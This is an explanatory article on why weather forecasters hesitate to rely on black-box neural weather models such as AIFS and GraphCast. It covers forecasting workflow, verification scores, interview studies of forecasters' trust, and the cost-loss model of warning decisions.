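# Why weather forecasters distrust black-box neural models, and what operational use would require

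## How a forecast office works and what neural models change

National weather services forecast for the public and, in most countries, issue the official warnings of storms, floods, snow and heat. Since the 1960s they have relied more and more on physics-based models, also called numerical weather prediction models, which start with an estimate of the present weather and solve equations for the atmosphere to predict what comes next. In about 2022, researchers began to publish neural weather models, which are neural networks that predict the weather from patterns in decades of past data without solving those equations. On many standard scores, neural models now match or beat physics-based ones, and several weather services run them every day.

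Forecasters still have reasons to hesitate, and not all of them concern accuracy. A model's accuracy doesn't settle whether anyone can justify a particular forecast, or who is responsible if that forecast fails. Even when a model has an excellent record, the forecaster on shift may be unable to tell an emergency manager why it made its forecast.

### From measurements to a warning

Every forecast starts with measurements. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body that produces global forecasts for its member states, receives around 800 million observations a day. After quality control, it makes about 60 million available to its forecasting system, most of them from about 90 satellite instruments, according to ECMWF's *From space to forecast* (2026). Weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys supply the rest and help reveal biases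 in the satellite data.

A physics-based model needs a starting value for every variable at every point of a grid, but measurements are patchy, come in at different times and contain errors. Forecast offices therefore estimate the starting values through a process called data assimilation. The Met Office, the UK's national weather service, takes its previous forecast for the current hour and corrects it towards the new observations. The size of the correction depends on the estimated uncertainty of both the forecast and the observations. The result, called the analysis, is the best estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. One reading can change several variables in the analysis. For example, a fall in pressure at a station also changes the wind nearby, because the two are physically linked. The Met Office repeats the procedure every six hours for its global model and every hour for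 its UK model.

Forecasters then wait hours for the model's output. According to LibreTexts, an open textbook, the data take a few hours to reach the forecast centre, and assimilation takes a few more before the model can start. *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak, Bailey and colleagues) gives the 2012 schedule for the US national centre that forecasts rainfall. For a run starting from midnight UTC (the world's reference time), output from two US models was available at 3 and 5 a.m., and ECMWF's at 7 a.m. The forecasters issued their own rain forecast at 10 a.m.

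A single run gives one possible future. Because small errors in the analysis grow, weather centres also run an ensemble of forecasts for the same time from slightly different starting points, and the spread of these forecasts shows the uncertainty. *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* (2026) describes how ECMWF makes the starting points for its physics-based ensemble by adding small disturbances to the analysis, some of which come from a set of parallel analyses. If 17 of 51 forecasts show heavy rain in a town, the raw probability of heavy rain is one in three.

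All of this output is guidance, meaning anything a forecaster consults before deciding on a forecast. Bloomer, in *The Challenges and Complexities of Weather Forecasting*, describes a forecaster's shift at the US National Weather Service. The forecaster first studies the current weather using satellite images, surface readings and a briefing by colleagues. For the next few hours, the forecaster mostly projects the movement of existing weather systems, and beyond a day relies more on models. The models often disagree. Bloomer says forecasters prefer one that is handling the current weather well, produces realistic-looking output, and does not change much from one run to the next. They may also decide that no model is reliable that day.

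Forecasters edit the forecast on screen as grids, which are maps of numbers for temperature, wind, rain and so on. The National Weather Service gives its 122 local forecast offices a common starting point, the National Blend of Models, which combines the output of many models. For temperature, wind speed and similar quantities, the blend corrects each model for its errors over roughly the past 60 to 120 days and gives more weight to models that have lately done well (Manikin and Rudack, 2026, *An Overview of the National Blend of Models (NBM)*). Local offices edit the result for days 0 to 3. For days 4 to 7, over the contiguous United States, the blend already serves as the official gridded forecast, with only minor edits by the national centre. According to the National Weather Service's *Forecast Process*, offices compare their grids with their neighbours' and settle discrepancies, and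 then software turns the numbers into worded forecasts that the forecaster can adjust.

If dangerous weather is possible, a US office issues a watch, which advises people to follow the updates. If the office expects the event, it issues a warning, and people should prepare. Roberts (2025), of the Met Office, notes that the decision to issue a warning involves factors that are not always meteorological or easy to quantify, so it is hard to formalise and keep consistent. After the storm, Bloomer's forecasters telephone weather spotters across the area to find out how much rain or snow fell and what it damaged.

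### What forecasters add to the models

Novak and colleagues report one of the longest records of how much forecasters improve on model output. Over two decades, forecasters at the US centre beat two US physics-based models by 20–40% on a standard score for predicting an inch of rain in 24 hours, one day ahead. Over a shorter period, they beat ECMWF's stronger model by 5–15%. But they could not beat the best statistically corrected ensemble available at about the same time, either for rain or for maximum temperature. Their scores also rose and fell with the models' scores from year to year (the correlations were 0.91 and 0.88 for the two US models), so much of the long-term gain in their scores came from better guidance.

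Those figures end in 2012 and cover the accuracy of forecasts for two quantities. Forecasters also keep a forecast steady from one update to the next, keep its parts consistent (a wind shift should arrive with its front) and help users decide what to do. Novak and colleagues list these contributions but do not measure them.

Flood forecasting offers a more recent comparison. Eos' *Keeping Humans in the Loop Improves Flood Forecasting* reports a study by Tran and colleagues of 50 river locations in California and Nevada, with forecasts from 2012 to 2022 and lead times of one to 96 hours. Forecasters working with a traditional river model generally predicted flows and flood peaks better than machine-learning models did, though the machine-learning models could do better at very short lead times. The researchers credit the forecasters' ability to recognise model errors and allow for poor input.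 The abstract of the study, *The value of forecasters in the loop in real time flood forecasting*, adds that the forecasters stayed ahead even when the machine-learning models received observed weather and the forecasters had only biased weather predictions. The study compared a person plus a river model with an algorithm working alone, so it cannot show how well the algorithm would have done with the same person supervising it.

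### How the two kinds of model produce a forecast

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid of boxes and applies the equations of fluid dynamics to each. It starts from the analysis and calculates the state of the air a short step ahead, usually a few minutes, then uses that state to calculate the next one. The Encyclopedia of the Environment's *Introduction to weather forecasting* describes the forecast as this chain of successive states. Modellers represent processes smaller than a box, such as a single shower cloud, with approximate formulas that they tune. The model requires so much arithmetic that it runs on a supercomputer.

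A neural weather model also moves forward in steps, but the steps are longer and the model learns the rule for each step from data. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) describes how ECMWF trains its neural model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). The training uses data from 1979 onward in ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather that ECMWF made by running data assimilation over old observations. In the first stage, the network receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state six hours later. An algorithm compares the prediction with the ERA5 analysis for that time and adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, to shrink the difference. It repeats this across the decades of data.

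In the second stage of training, the network's output becomes its next input for up to 12 steps, or 72 hours, so that training also covers the errors that build up from step to step. This stage uses only data from 2016 to 2022, when observations were denser and the climate was closer to today's. After training, the network makes a ten-day forecast in 40 six-hour steps.

Those steps take minutes on graphics processors. *Beyond Resolution* (2025), a study of weather data for Alpine renewable energy, describes AIFS as about 1,000 times more energy-efficient than conventional systems. It also reports that Bris, another neural model, produces a ten-day forecast in two to three minutes on a single processor. Runs that use so little time and energy make much larger ensembles practical.

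But the saving applies only to the model run. Most neural models still start from an analysis made by a physics-based system. The AIFS ensemble takes its starting points from ECMWF's physics-based system and interpolates them to a coarser grid. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) notes that forecasters get AIFS output earlier than output from the physics-based chain. They still wait just as long for the observations to arrive and for assimilation to finish.

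The dependence also affects forecast quality. ECMWF fine-tuned one version of AIFS, for forecasts weeks ahead, on its own operational analyses, and *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) acknowledges that the model's skill depends on them. The "observations" against which researchers compare neural forecasts also currently tend to be analyses from physics-based models, as Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*. So an office that adopts a neural model still depends on the physics-based system and inherits any errors in the analysis.

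ECMWF is testing an exception, a prototype called AI-DOP (Direct Observation Prediction) that steps through the latest 30 hours of measurements in six-hour windows and forecasts from there without an analysis. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) reports that the forecasts are ready within minutes of the latest observations arriving. So far the prototype uses a limited subset of the available observations.

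Nowcasting, the forecasting of rain or storms for the next few hours, is a different task from global forecasting, and good results in one are weak evidence of skill in the other. A global neural model such as AIFS predicts pressure, wind, temperature and other variables for the whole planet, days ahead, on a grid of roughly 30 km. A nowcasting system covers one region and works mostly from radar images, which show rain every few minutes at a scale of about a kilometre. The traditional method moves the existing rain along its recent track, which works until storms grow or die. A neural nowcasting network predicts the next radar images from the last several. The two timescales suit different parts of a forecaster's job. Novak and colleagues describe forecasters who concentrate on observations for the first 6 to 12 hours and depend almost exclusively on blends of models beyond 36 hours.

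### How forecasters score a forecast

Verification is the systematic comparison of forecasts with what happened. For an event such as heavy rain, it starts with a table of yes-or-no forecasts against yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose an office forecasts every day for 400 days whether a town will get heavy rain the next day, and heavy rain falls on 40 of the days it forecast.

| | Heavy rain fell | No heavy rain |
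|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain forecast | 30 hits | 20 false alarms |
| Heavy rain not forecast | 10 misses | 340 correct quiet days |

A hit is an event that the office forecast and that happened; a miss happened without a forecast; a false alarm is a forecast with no event. Three scores follow:

- Probability of detection = hits / (hits + misses) = 30/40 = 0.75. The office caught three-quarters of the events.
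- False alarm ratio = false alarms / (hits + false alarms) = 20/50 = 0.40. Two in five of its heavy-rain forecasts came to nothing.
- Critical success index = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms) = 30/60 = 0.50.

All of these leave out the 340 quiet days because including them can give a poor forecast a high score. The office was right on 370 of 400 days, or 92.5%, but someone who never forecast heavy rain would be right on 90% and miss every event.

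There is also a tradeoff between detecting events and avoiding false alarms. Suppose the office becomes more cautious and forecasts heavy rain on 90 days, catching 36 of the 40 events. Its probability of detection rises to 0.90, but 54 of the 90 forecasts are false alarms, a false alarm ratio of 0.60, and its critical success index drops to 36/94, about 0.38. Whether the office is worse as a result depends on how much harm a missed event does to the town.

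US forecasters call the critical success index the threat score, and their national centre has used it to track its rain forecasts since 1961, according to Sukovich et al. (2014). Scores can look low to a newcomer. When forecasting an inch of rain in 24 hours, one day ahead, the main US global model scored 0.14 in 1993 and 0.25 in 2012.

For quantities such as temperature the usual score is the root mean square error, or RMSE. With forecasts $f_i$ and observed values $o_i$ at $n$ points,

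$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - o_i)^2}$$

RMSE gives large errors extra weight because it squares them. Errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5 degrees average 2 degrees but give an RMSE of about 2.6. This penalises forecasts that put sharp-edged weather in slightly the wrong place. Suppose a model forecasts a 20 mm storm over one town, and the storm hits the next town instead. The RMSE over the two towns is 20 mm. A forecast of no rain in either town would score about 14 mm, and a forecast of 10 mm in both would score 10 mm, the best of the three, although neither town got 10 mm. Developers trained many early neural models to minimise squared error, so McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues (2026) caution in *WP-MIP* that these models' advantage on RMSE may be partly superficial.

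Probabilities need a different check. They are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. Nobody can call a single 30% forecast right or wrong, but a few hundred of them will show whether they are calibrated. Calibration isn't enough, though. In the invented town, a forecast of 10% every day would be perfectly calibrated over the 400 days, but useless to anyone deciding whether to close a road.

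### What "black box" means

A black box is a model whose users can see its inputs and outputs but not why one led to the other. Neural weather models are black boxes mainly because their weights do not correspond to anything a meteorologist has a name for, not because they are secret. ECMWF builds AIFS with open-source software, and anyone with a copy of a trained network can read every weight in it. The Met Office's *AI in weather science* contrasts equations that represent the governing physics with patterns in data "that are not represented explicitly".

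Physics-based models are easier to check than neural models, but the difference is one of degree. No forecaster follows a shower through a physics-based model's billions of calculations, and the model's formulas for clouds are partly empirical. Still, a forecaster who doubts its rain can look at the moisture and rising air that produced it and compare them with a weather-balloon reading. A neural model may not output those quantities, and even if it does, nothing in its construction guarantees that its rain follows from them.

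Bloomer's reasons for preferring one model to another still apply to a black box, because they concern the output. A forecaster can check a neural forecast against the current weather, judge whether its maps look realistic, and compare successive runs. It is harder to decide whether to issue a warning when the neural model disagrees with all the other guidance, because the forecaster has to judge whether it has detected something real.

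### Where neural models stand in late 2026

By late 2026 neural models had joined routine forecasting without replacing the physics-based ones. ECMWF runs both, and Manikin and Rudack listed two neural models as inputs to the version of the US blend scheduled for April 2026. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) announced experimental neural forecasts up to six weeks ahead, and its *Forecast-in-a-Box* (2026) describes a pilot that runs neural forecasts on desktop-like computers. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues lead a comparison of forecasts from 11 institutions, backed by the World Meteorological Organization. They report that neural models produce highly accurate ten-day forecasts, but conclude that current ones cannot directly replace physics-based models because they produce only some of the quantities that weather services need and make systematic errors in dangerous weather. The main response so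 far is the hybrid model, which steers the large-scale flow of a physics-based model towards a neural forecast and uses that model's equations to calculate the local detail.

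## What forecasters say about neural models

Since 2021, researchers have asked forecasters in the United States and Norway what they think of guidance that uses machine learning, which includes neural networks. Nobody in the largest set of interviews opposed such guidance. Most forecasters would use it once they knew its record, especially in dangerous weather, and had seen for themselves how it performed in many different situations.

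Forecasters' answers are evidence about trust, which is their willingness to rely on a model. They are much weaker evidence about trustworthiness, which is whether the model deserves that reliance, because a forecaster can trust a poor model or ignore a good one for years.

### Open to it, with reservations

For *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use* (2024), Wirz, Demuth and colleagues interviewed 29 US forecasters between October 2021 and July 2023. They drew local offices at random from areas prone to severe thunderstorms or coastal fog, then one of three job types within each office. If an office had no time or no interested forecaster, they drew another office. The first 16 interviews dealt with severe thunderstorms and the other 13 with fog. In each interview, the forecaster examined a prototype machine-learning product and answered general questions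 about AI in forecasting.

The researchers also checked whether the name puts forecasters off. In 17 interviews they called the product AI/ML (artificial intelligence and machine learning) throughout. In the other 12 they gave the same technical details but called it only "new guidance", and told the forecaster the truth at the end. Several of the 12 had worked it out by then, mostly in the later interviews. None of them said that learning this lowered their opinion of the product. One answered that guidance is just guidance. Another said they would probably have assumed the product was better if told earlier, because machine learning sounded "newer, better, shinier", but admitted that this was probably the wrong way to think about it. A third, who had been neutral to slightly negative about machine learning, became more positive after learning that it had produced something so similar to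 familiar guidance. Several forecasters disliked the term "artificial intelligence", which they connected with films and headlines, and only one of the 29 preferred it to "machine learning".

Some forecasters were eager for more machine learning in forecasting, some were open to it without saying much, and a group that the researchers label "Open, but…" had reservations. That group was larger in the later interviews, by which time forecasters were mentioning global neural models such as Pangu-Weather and GraphCast by name. The study can't show whether closer acquaintance made forecasters more cautious, because the later interviews also covered a different subject, fog, and a different mix of regions. None of the interviewees voiced opposition, but Wirz and colleagues point out that some may not have felt comfortable doing so to the researchers, and that opponents may have declined the interview.

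The forecasters had specific fears:

- Machine-learning models may miss rare or extreme events, because their training data hold few examples.
- Forecasters may come to rely on a model in places or situations that its training data did not cover.
- The model may be too much of a black box for a forecaster to use it with confidence on shift.
- Its forecast may jump from one run to the next instead of changing smoothly.
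- It may replace forecasters, or push them out of the forecasting process.

One fog forecaster, who had used machine learning for a master's degree, explained how people come to trust a tool where they shouldn't. It does well within the narrow range of its training data, so people start to trust it and then use it outside that range. No laws of physics keep its answers plausible there, so it could fail more badly than a physics-based model would. For extremes, this forecaster would trust a physics-based model over one that had seen "one example in its whole test case for that county". The evidence on this fear is mixed. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues found systematic errors in dangerous weather, but *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* reports that AIFS predicted the record snowfall on the US Gulf Coast in January 2025 ten days ahead.

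Some forecasters were hopeful about machine-learning models for mistaken reasons. Several expected a model to keep learning from each forecast it got wrong, but developers currently tend to train a model once, run it with fixed weights, and perhaps retrain it occasionally. Another forecaster praised such models for being free of human bias, though the storm product in these interviews had learned from images that people labelled by hand. Forecasters who trust a model because of beliefs like these could lose that trust when it repeats the same error for a whole winter.

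The interviews give only limited support to the suspicion that forecasters doubt the models because they fear being replaced. Many worried about their jobs, while others had heard the worry from colleagues but didn't share it. Those who worried still said they would take any tool that improved warnings, and several expected to spend less time studying model output and more time advising emergency managers, the coast guard and the public. However, public employees might be expected to give a researcher these answers whatever their real views.

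### What raised trust in an unfamiliar product

*Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (Cains, Wirz and colleagues, 2024) uses the same 16 thunderstorm interviews to examine more closely how forecasters assess a product they have never seen. Each interview lasted about an hour and a half, with one forecaster from each of 16 offices. The forecasters had between one and 29 years of experience, with a median of 16.

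Nine of the forecasters examined a neural network that estimates whether a storm will be a supercell (a long-lived storm with a rotating updraft), part of a line of storms, or disorganised. Each type brings different hazards. The other seven examined a product that gives the probability of hail at least 2.5 cm across, using a random forest, which combines the answers of many simple decision trees. Both products forecast up to 36 hours ahead. They process output from physics-based models that many of the forecasters already used, so neither is a neural weather model like AIFS.

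Before the interview, each forecaster rated 20 attributes of guidance as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. They rated each attribute twice, once for getting to know a product and once for using it on shift. The table sorts the attributes by whether at least half of the 16 forecasters rated them essential.

| Essential to at least half | Attributes |
|---|---|
| In training and on shift | Comparing the guidance with observations; knowing its failure modes; knowing how it verifies; knowing how it verifies against other guidance; interacting with it on screen; sampling it to see the inputs behind an output; knowing its input variables |
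| In training only | Knowing why it works or fails; knowing how it derives its output; knowing its training data; examining its predictions for past cases |
| On shift only | Comparing it with similar guidance for the same time; seeing how its forecast changes over time |
| In neither | Seeing how much its output varies across cases; knowing who developed it; knowing the technique; knowing the weight of each input; knowing which information counted most towards the output; a resemblance to existing products; smoothed maps |

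The bottom row includes two items that seem to address the black-box problem, the weight of each input and the information that counted most, which the survey illustrated with rankings and heat maps. Fewer than half of the forecasters called either one essential. They cared more about when the guidance fails and how it has scored. With only 16 forecasters, one different answer could move an item to another row, and those who didn't call an item essential could still have called it useful.

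In the interview, each forecaster read one background slide about the product and rated its trustworthiness from 0 ("can't be trusted at all") to 10 ("completely trustworthy"). Three of the seven who had the hail product refused to give a number because they didn't know enough about it. The other 13 gave ratings from 2 to 8. Forecasters who gave low ratings said they had seen no verification of the product and had no experience with it, while those who gave high ratings said it matched their own understanding of how such storms behave and met a need.

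Each forecaster then opened six virtual sticky notes, one for each kind of information about the product, and thought aloud while reading. They dragged each note to a panel marked "Decrease", "No Impact" or "Increase".

| Information | Raised trust | No effect | Lowered trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification results | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Technique | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Training | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Developers | 11 | 5 | 0 |
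| Interactive display (storm type only) | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Input variables (hail only) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Results with a second physics-based model (storm type only) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Comparison with the national hail outlook (hail only) | 4 | 3 | 0 |

(The counts for training add up to 14, and the paper doesn't account for the other two forecasters.)

Thirteen of the 16 forecasters trusted the product more after reading about its technique, yet fewer than half had called knowing the technique essential. Forecasters seem to welcome such information without requiring it. The two unmoved by the verification results said they had too little information to interpret the statistics. Another forecaster correctly noticed that the hail product did well on unlikely events, which is unusual for guidance, but wondered whether this was a misreading.

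Forecasters disagreed only about the results with a second physics-based model. The developers had trained the neural network on the first model's output and then applied it to the second's. Two forecasters rated the product lower for this, an example of the fear about use beyond the training data. Four rated it higher, partly because they knew the second model well and its storms were where they expected them.

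When the forecasters rated the product again at the end, their ratings ran from 3.5 to 9, and most were 7 or above. But higher ratings did not mean that forecasters were ready to use the product. One who settled on about 6 wanted to see more events and compare them with actual radar. Another gave it an 8 but still wouldn't completely trust it, because machine learning can produce spurious results and two cases were too few.

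The slides described products with respectable scores, so the counts are evidence of what reassures forecasters, but can't show how much trust a bad record would destroy. Cains and colleagues warn against treating the counts as a checklist. Forecasters also gave the same answer for different reasons. For example, several trusted the storm product more because people had labelled its training images, while others saw the labelling as a source of error, since forecasters often disagree about a storm's type.

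### How trust forms

Cains and colleagues conclude that forecasters come to trust guidance through a process with three phases, which can overlap. They note that forecasters treat most new tools this way, whether or not the tools use AI.

When forecasters first see a new product, they compare it with their conceptual model, a mental picture of how a certain kind of storm forms, moves and dies. One forecaster immediately gave the storm product an 8 because its storms developed as expected, but added that a mismatch wouldn't have proved it wrong. Another noticed a supercell behind the leading line of storms, an odd place for one, and wanted to know the product's inputs to look them up. If the inputs included tracks of rotating updrafts, for instance, the forecaster could check whether one ran through that spot.

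This check favours guidance that agrees with what the forecaster already expects, which teaches them little, and counts against guidance that differs. A neural model that picked up a real but unusual development would therefore start at a disadvantage.

Forecasters want to learn the technical details between shifts, including how the product verifies, what data its developers trained it on, and how it handled past storms. One asked for the training before the storm season to explain how the model derives its probabilities, and did not necessarily need that explanation for reference on the day of a severe event.

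Forecasters then use the model, or watch it run, in real weather. Over the years an experienced forecaster builds what one of them called a "catalog or library in their mind" of which model does better in which situation. One forecaster's favourite model had known weaknesses, and the forecaster adjusted for them. A forecaster who knows that a model runs too warm on the coldest winter nights can lower its forecast minimum temperature. A document can't convey all of this knowledge. One forecaster had no objection to white papers and videos but didn't necessarily believe a model until trying it personally a couple of times. Another said that once or twice was not enough.

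Forecasters have little time on shift to get to know a new model. Bostrom, Demuth and colleagues write in *Trust and trustworthy artificial intelligence* that new observations and model output arrive every few minutes to every few hours, and that forecasters must assess them, decide on the danger and issue dozens of kinds of product, many by fixed deadlines. New guidance competes with tools they already know. One forecaster whom Cains and colleagues interviewed sometimes checks after an event whether a new tool would have helped. This takes no time during the storm, but it is a slow way to learn how a model behaves.

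Bostrom and colleagues also distinguish trust in a kind of guidance from confidence in a particular forecast. A forecaster may think a model is often skilful in one weather situation and still have low confidence in its prediction in another. Average scores help with general trust, but to make a decision about tonight's storm, the forecaster needs to know how well the model predicts similar storms.

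Researchers disagree about whether anyone can say that a forecaster trusts a model too much or too little. Some argue that trust should match the model's measured performance, so a forecaster who ignores a model with an excellent record is making an error. Others hold that trust is partly emotional and depends on the user's goals and situation, so it can't be judged by performance alone. The forecasters' accounts are consistent with both positions. A model can do badly in one valley even if its national score is accurate, and the forecaster who covers that valley has good reason to trust it less than the score suggests. But a forecaster who remembers two embarrassing failures and has forgotten 50 good forecasts trusts the model too little.

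### Conditions set by Norwegian forecasters

*Forecaster perspectives on model quality and verification at the Norwegian Meteorological Institute* (Remes, Køltzow and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops in which the institute asked its own forecasters about trust. The workshops took place at its three main forecasting offices, in Tromsø in April 2024, Bergen in December 2024 and Oslo in June 2025. Fifty forecasters attended, all of whom work shifts and issue warnings among other duties. Each workshop lasted about three hours and began with presentations on verification and the latest seasonal results for the region, followed by a discussion. Forecasters also wrote anonymous comments on sticky notes.

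The organisers put the question about AI only in Bergen and Oslo, because at the time of the Tromsø workshop neural models were not yet close to operational use. So fewer than 50 people answered it. The question was what it would take for them to trust AI forecasts in the same way as traditional ones. They asked for:

- verification by the standard methods, against observations and against the physics-based models, with equal or better results for the quantities that matter most in decisions;
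- case studies of rare, extreme and high-impact weather;
- at least 6 to 12 months of parallel running, with the neural forecasts in the same software as the existing ones;
- clear information about the training data, including their quality and whether they contain extreme events;
- forecasts that are physically realistic, make sense as weather patterns and are consistent from one variable to another;
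- regular news of improvements, and a part in development from an early stage.

The test period has to be long because a model's behaviour changes with the seasons. A trial from May to September would cover thunderstorms but miss snow, freezing rain and the worst Atlantic gales. Forecasters also thought real use would reveal strengths, weaknesses and artefacts that don't show up in summary scores. But even a full year might not include an extreme storm, so they wanted case studies as well.

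None of the conditions requires an explanation of individual forecasts. The closest is the request for information on how the model works and how its developers built and trained it, much of which a good manual could provide. In this respect the Norwegians asked for less than the participants in the user studies behind the Korean *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model* (2025), who wanted to see the model's reasoning as well as its record and confidence.

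The forecasters also criticised their physics-based models. The organisers asked them to write a type of weather or a model on a sticky note and place it on a board, further right for better guidance and higher up if they felt surer of their judgement. Sixty per cent of the notes were on the poor side, mostly with high confidence. Forecasters generally rated guidance as poor for fog, cloud, showers and intense rain, and good for widespread steady rain, pressure and waves. The percentage counts notes rather than people, and someone with a free choice of subject will probably write about a problem. Still, these forecasters use guidance every day that they consider poor in places. They can do so because they know its weaknesses, and several of those they named match the institute's verification reports.

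Model developers and verification scientists ran the workshops and opened each one with a talk on verification, so it is not surprising that forecasters then asked for verification. Remes and colleagues acknowledge that this framing may have influenced the findings, and that notes from an informal discussion lack the depth of structured interviews.

Germany's weather service, the DWD, has already tried something close to the long trial that the Norwegians asked for. Before its neural model AICON became operational, its forecasters compared it with other models almost daily, concentrating on rain, temperature, wind and pressure over Germany and Central Europe up to three days ahead. According to *AICON* (2026), the comparison was meant to give forecasters time to learn the model's properties and build trust, and to collect feedback for the developers. The forecasters judged its rain forecasts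 as good as those of ICON, the service's physics-based model. In a few of the more extreme situations AICON underestimated the heaviest rain, but so did other models in the comparison. The forecasters used no quantitative measures, so the paper gives no figures for these judgements.

In *Regimes of Scale in AI Meteorology* (2026), an interview study, the head meteorologist of a private weather observation company calls for an "underwriter's lab for AI evaluation", a reference to the US organisation that certifies the safety of electrical goods. The meteorologist also wants this kind of independent evaluation for a company that sells measurements from new satellite sensors. An independent laboratory could check a model's scores, but forecasters would still have to learn for themselves how it behaves.

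### Ratings of global neural models

In the US interviews, forecasters examined prototypes that processed the output of physics-based models. *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts* (McGovern, 2025) gives some evidence on how forecasters rate global neural models. Its results come from the Hazardous Weather Testbed, a US programme in which forecasters and researchers try out experimental tools together. For five weeks in spring 2024, a new group of participants each week rated seven-day forecasts from three neural models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet v2. They also rated the Global Forecast System (GFS), the main US physics-based global model, for comparison. They looked at maps of winds, pressure patterns and temperature in areas of severe weather.

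The GFS had the highest average rating and was the best model on 11 of the 20 days. GraphCast was best on four days, and its average rating was statistically indistinguishable from that of the GFS. The other two neural models received lower ratings. Operational forecasters and other participants agreed that the GFS was the best model overall and GraphCast the best neural one. Participants were impressed with the neural models but thought they needed more work before operational use.

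People preferred the GFS more often than it had the best objective scores. McGovern's slides suggest they liked its more realistic detail. Smooth maps can have a good RMSE and still look wrong to a forecaster. The slides also report that the neural models changed more from run to run and from day to day than the GFS did, something forecasters told Wirz and colleagues they feared. The comparison may have favoured the GFS slightly, since participants judged every forecast against the GFS's own analysis.

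These ratings cover the models of spring 2024 at a lead time of one week. The US weather agency, NOAA, put its own neural global models into operation on December 17, 2025, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026). All of the US interviews and testbed ratings came before that. Forecasters who now see neural output on every shift may have become more comfortable with it, or may have new complaints.

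### Are physics-based models black boxes too?

Forecasters who call neural models black boxes already rely on physics-based models whose calculations they never follow, so some argue that opacity is a poor reason for hesitating to use a neural model.

Several interviewees cared more about how well a model works than how it was built. One told Cains and colleagues that they would be convinced right away by a model that performed well, and that someone in operations doesn't need to know what is in it. Another said it is critical to understand a model's strengths and limitations, but not necessarily how its developers derived it. In the interviews by Wirz and colleagues, several forecasters cared mainly about whether a product verified and helped them, and wouldn't mind finding out that they were already using machine learning.

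*An assessment of how domain experts evaluate Machine Learning in operational meteorology* (Harrison, McGovern and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 133 participants in the 2021 testbed, including forecasters, researchers and students, on how they judge machine-learning products and more traditional ones. Their answers differed little between the two kinds of product. They differed more by profession, with operational forecasters, researchers and academics disagreeing about which factors decide whether a new product succeeds. The survey is also evidence against the idea that forecasters hold machine learning to a special standard of transparency, though it took place before global neural models existed in their present form.

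Not every forecaster takes this view. One told Cains and colleagues, "I don't trust black boxes", and wanted to understand a model and see it in action before believing it. The same forecaster thought the inner details mattered less once they trusted a model, unless it was very sensitive to a particular input, such as humidity near the ground. A fog forecaster told Wirz and colleagues that a black box would be hard to trust even if it verified well, and that forecasters need "a peek under the hood". This forecaster gave the example of the National Blend of Models, which forecasters trusted more once they could see what went into it. The blend isn't a neural model, so the example supports part of the objection, since opacity bothers forecasters in conventional guidance too. But it also shows that they don't simply put up with opacity, and that a little openness can help.

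The objection weakens the claim that forecasters need to follow a model's internal calculations, since most have never done so and few ask to. It is weaker against two other reasons for treating neural models differently. One is that physics-based models have a track record going back decades. A forecaster with 16 years' experience knows many of the ways the GFS fails, but few of the ways a neural model introduced last year does. That difference will disappear if services leave their neural models unchanged for long enough. If developers retrain a model every few months, forecasters will have to relearn parts of its behavior each time.

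The other reason concerns weather for which no record exists. "I'll use it if it verifies" is a sound rule for ordinary rain, which a model forecasts hundreds of times a year, but it doesn't help with a storm that strikes a district once in 30 years on average, because a 12-month trial has only about a 3% chance of including one. A physics-based model has no local record for that storm either, but its equations apply to unprecedented weather as well as ordinary weather, which is why the fog forecaster with the master's degree preferred it for extremes. The equations don't guarantee a good forecast, since the model also relies on tuned approximations. Researchers can test whether physics-based models are safer in extreme weather by running both kinds of model on record-breaking events.

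## What a wrong forecast costs

Forecasters want to see a model's record before they rely on it, but much of that record is a count of errors, which does not measure the harm they do. A missed frost may do almost no harm in a city but destroy a fruit grower's crop for the year. A false alarm that sends a family to the cellar for twenty minutes does far less harm than one that empties a hospital. A model can therefore make fewer errors than its rivals and still serve some users worse.

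### When it pays to act

Meteorologists work out these costs with the cost-loss model, which goes back to the early twentieth century. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, sets it out for one user and one kind of bad weather, such as ice on a road. Before the event, the user can pay a cost C for protection. If the event arrives and the user has not paid, they suffer a loss L. Let p be the probability of the event. A user who protects pays C whatever happens. A user who takes the risk pays L with probability p and nothing otherwise, which averages out at pL. Protection is cheaper on average when

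$$C < pL, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

The fraction C/L is the user's cost-loss ratio, and it is also the probability at which they should start to act.

Suppose a warehouse owner can pay £20,000 to move the stock upstairs before heavy rain, and would lose £200,000 if the ground floor flooded with the stock still on it. The owner should move the stock whenever the chance of a flood is above 10%, because £20,000 is 10% of £200,000. If a model gives a 5% chance on nights when floods happen 20% of the time, the owner leaves the stock where it is and bears an expected loss of £40,000 instead of paying £20,000. The opposite error costs less. If the model gives 20% when the true chance is 5%, the owner spends £20,000 to avoid an expected loss of £10,000.

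A larger error can cost nothing. If the model gives a probability of 60% when the true probability is 20%, the owner moves the stock, which is also the right decision at 20%. But a neighbour who must pay £80,000 to protect bulkier goods, also worth £200,000, has a threshold of 40%. The same error leads the neighbour to spend £80,000 to avoid an expected loss of £40,000.

The model assumes that protection works completely, that the user can put a price on everything, and that they care only about the long-run average. Richardson shows that the rule still holds without these assumptions, though the threshold changes. If moving the stock saves only £150,000 of the £200,000, the threshold rises to 20,000/150,000, or about 13%. If a single flood would bankrupt the owner, it makes sense to act at a probability below 10%, as most people probably would.

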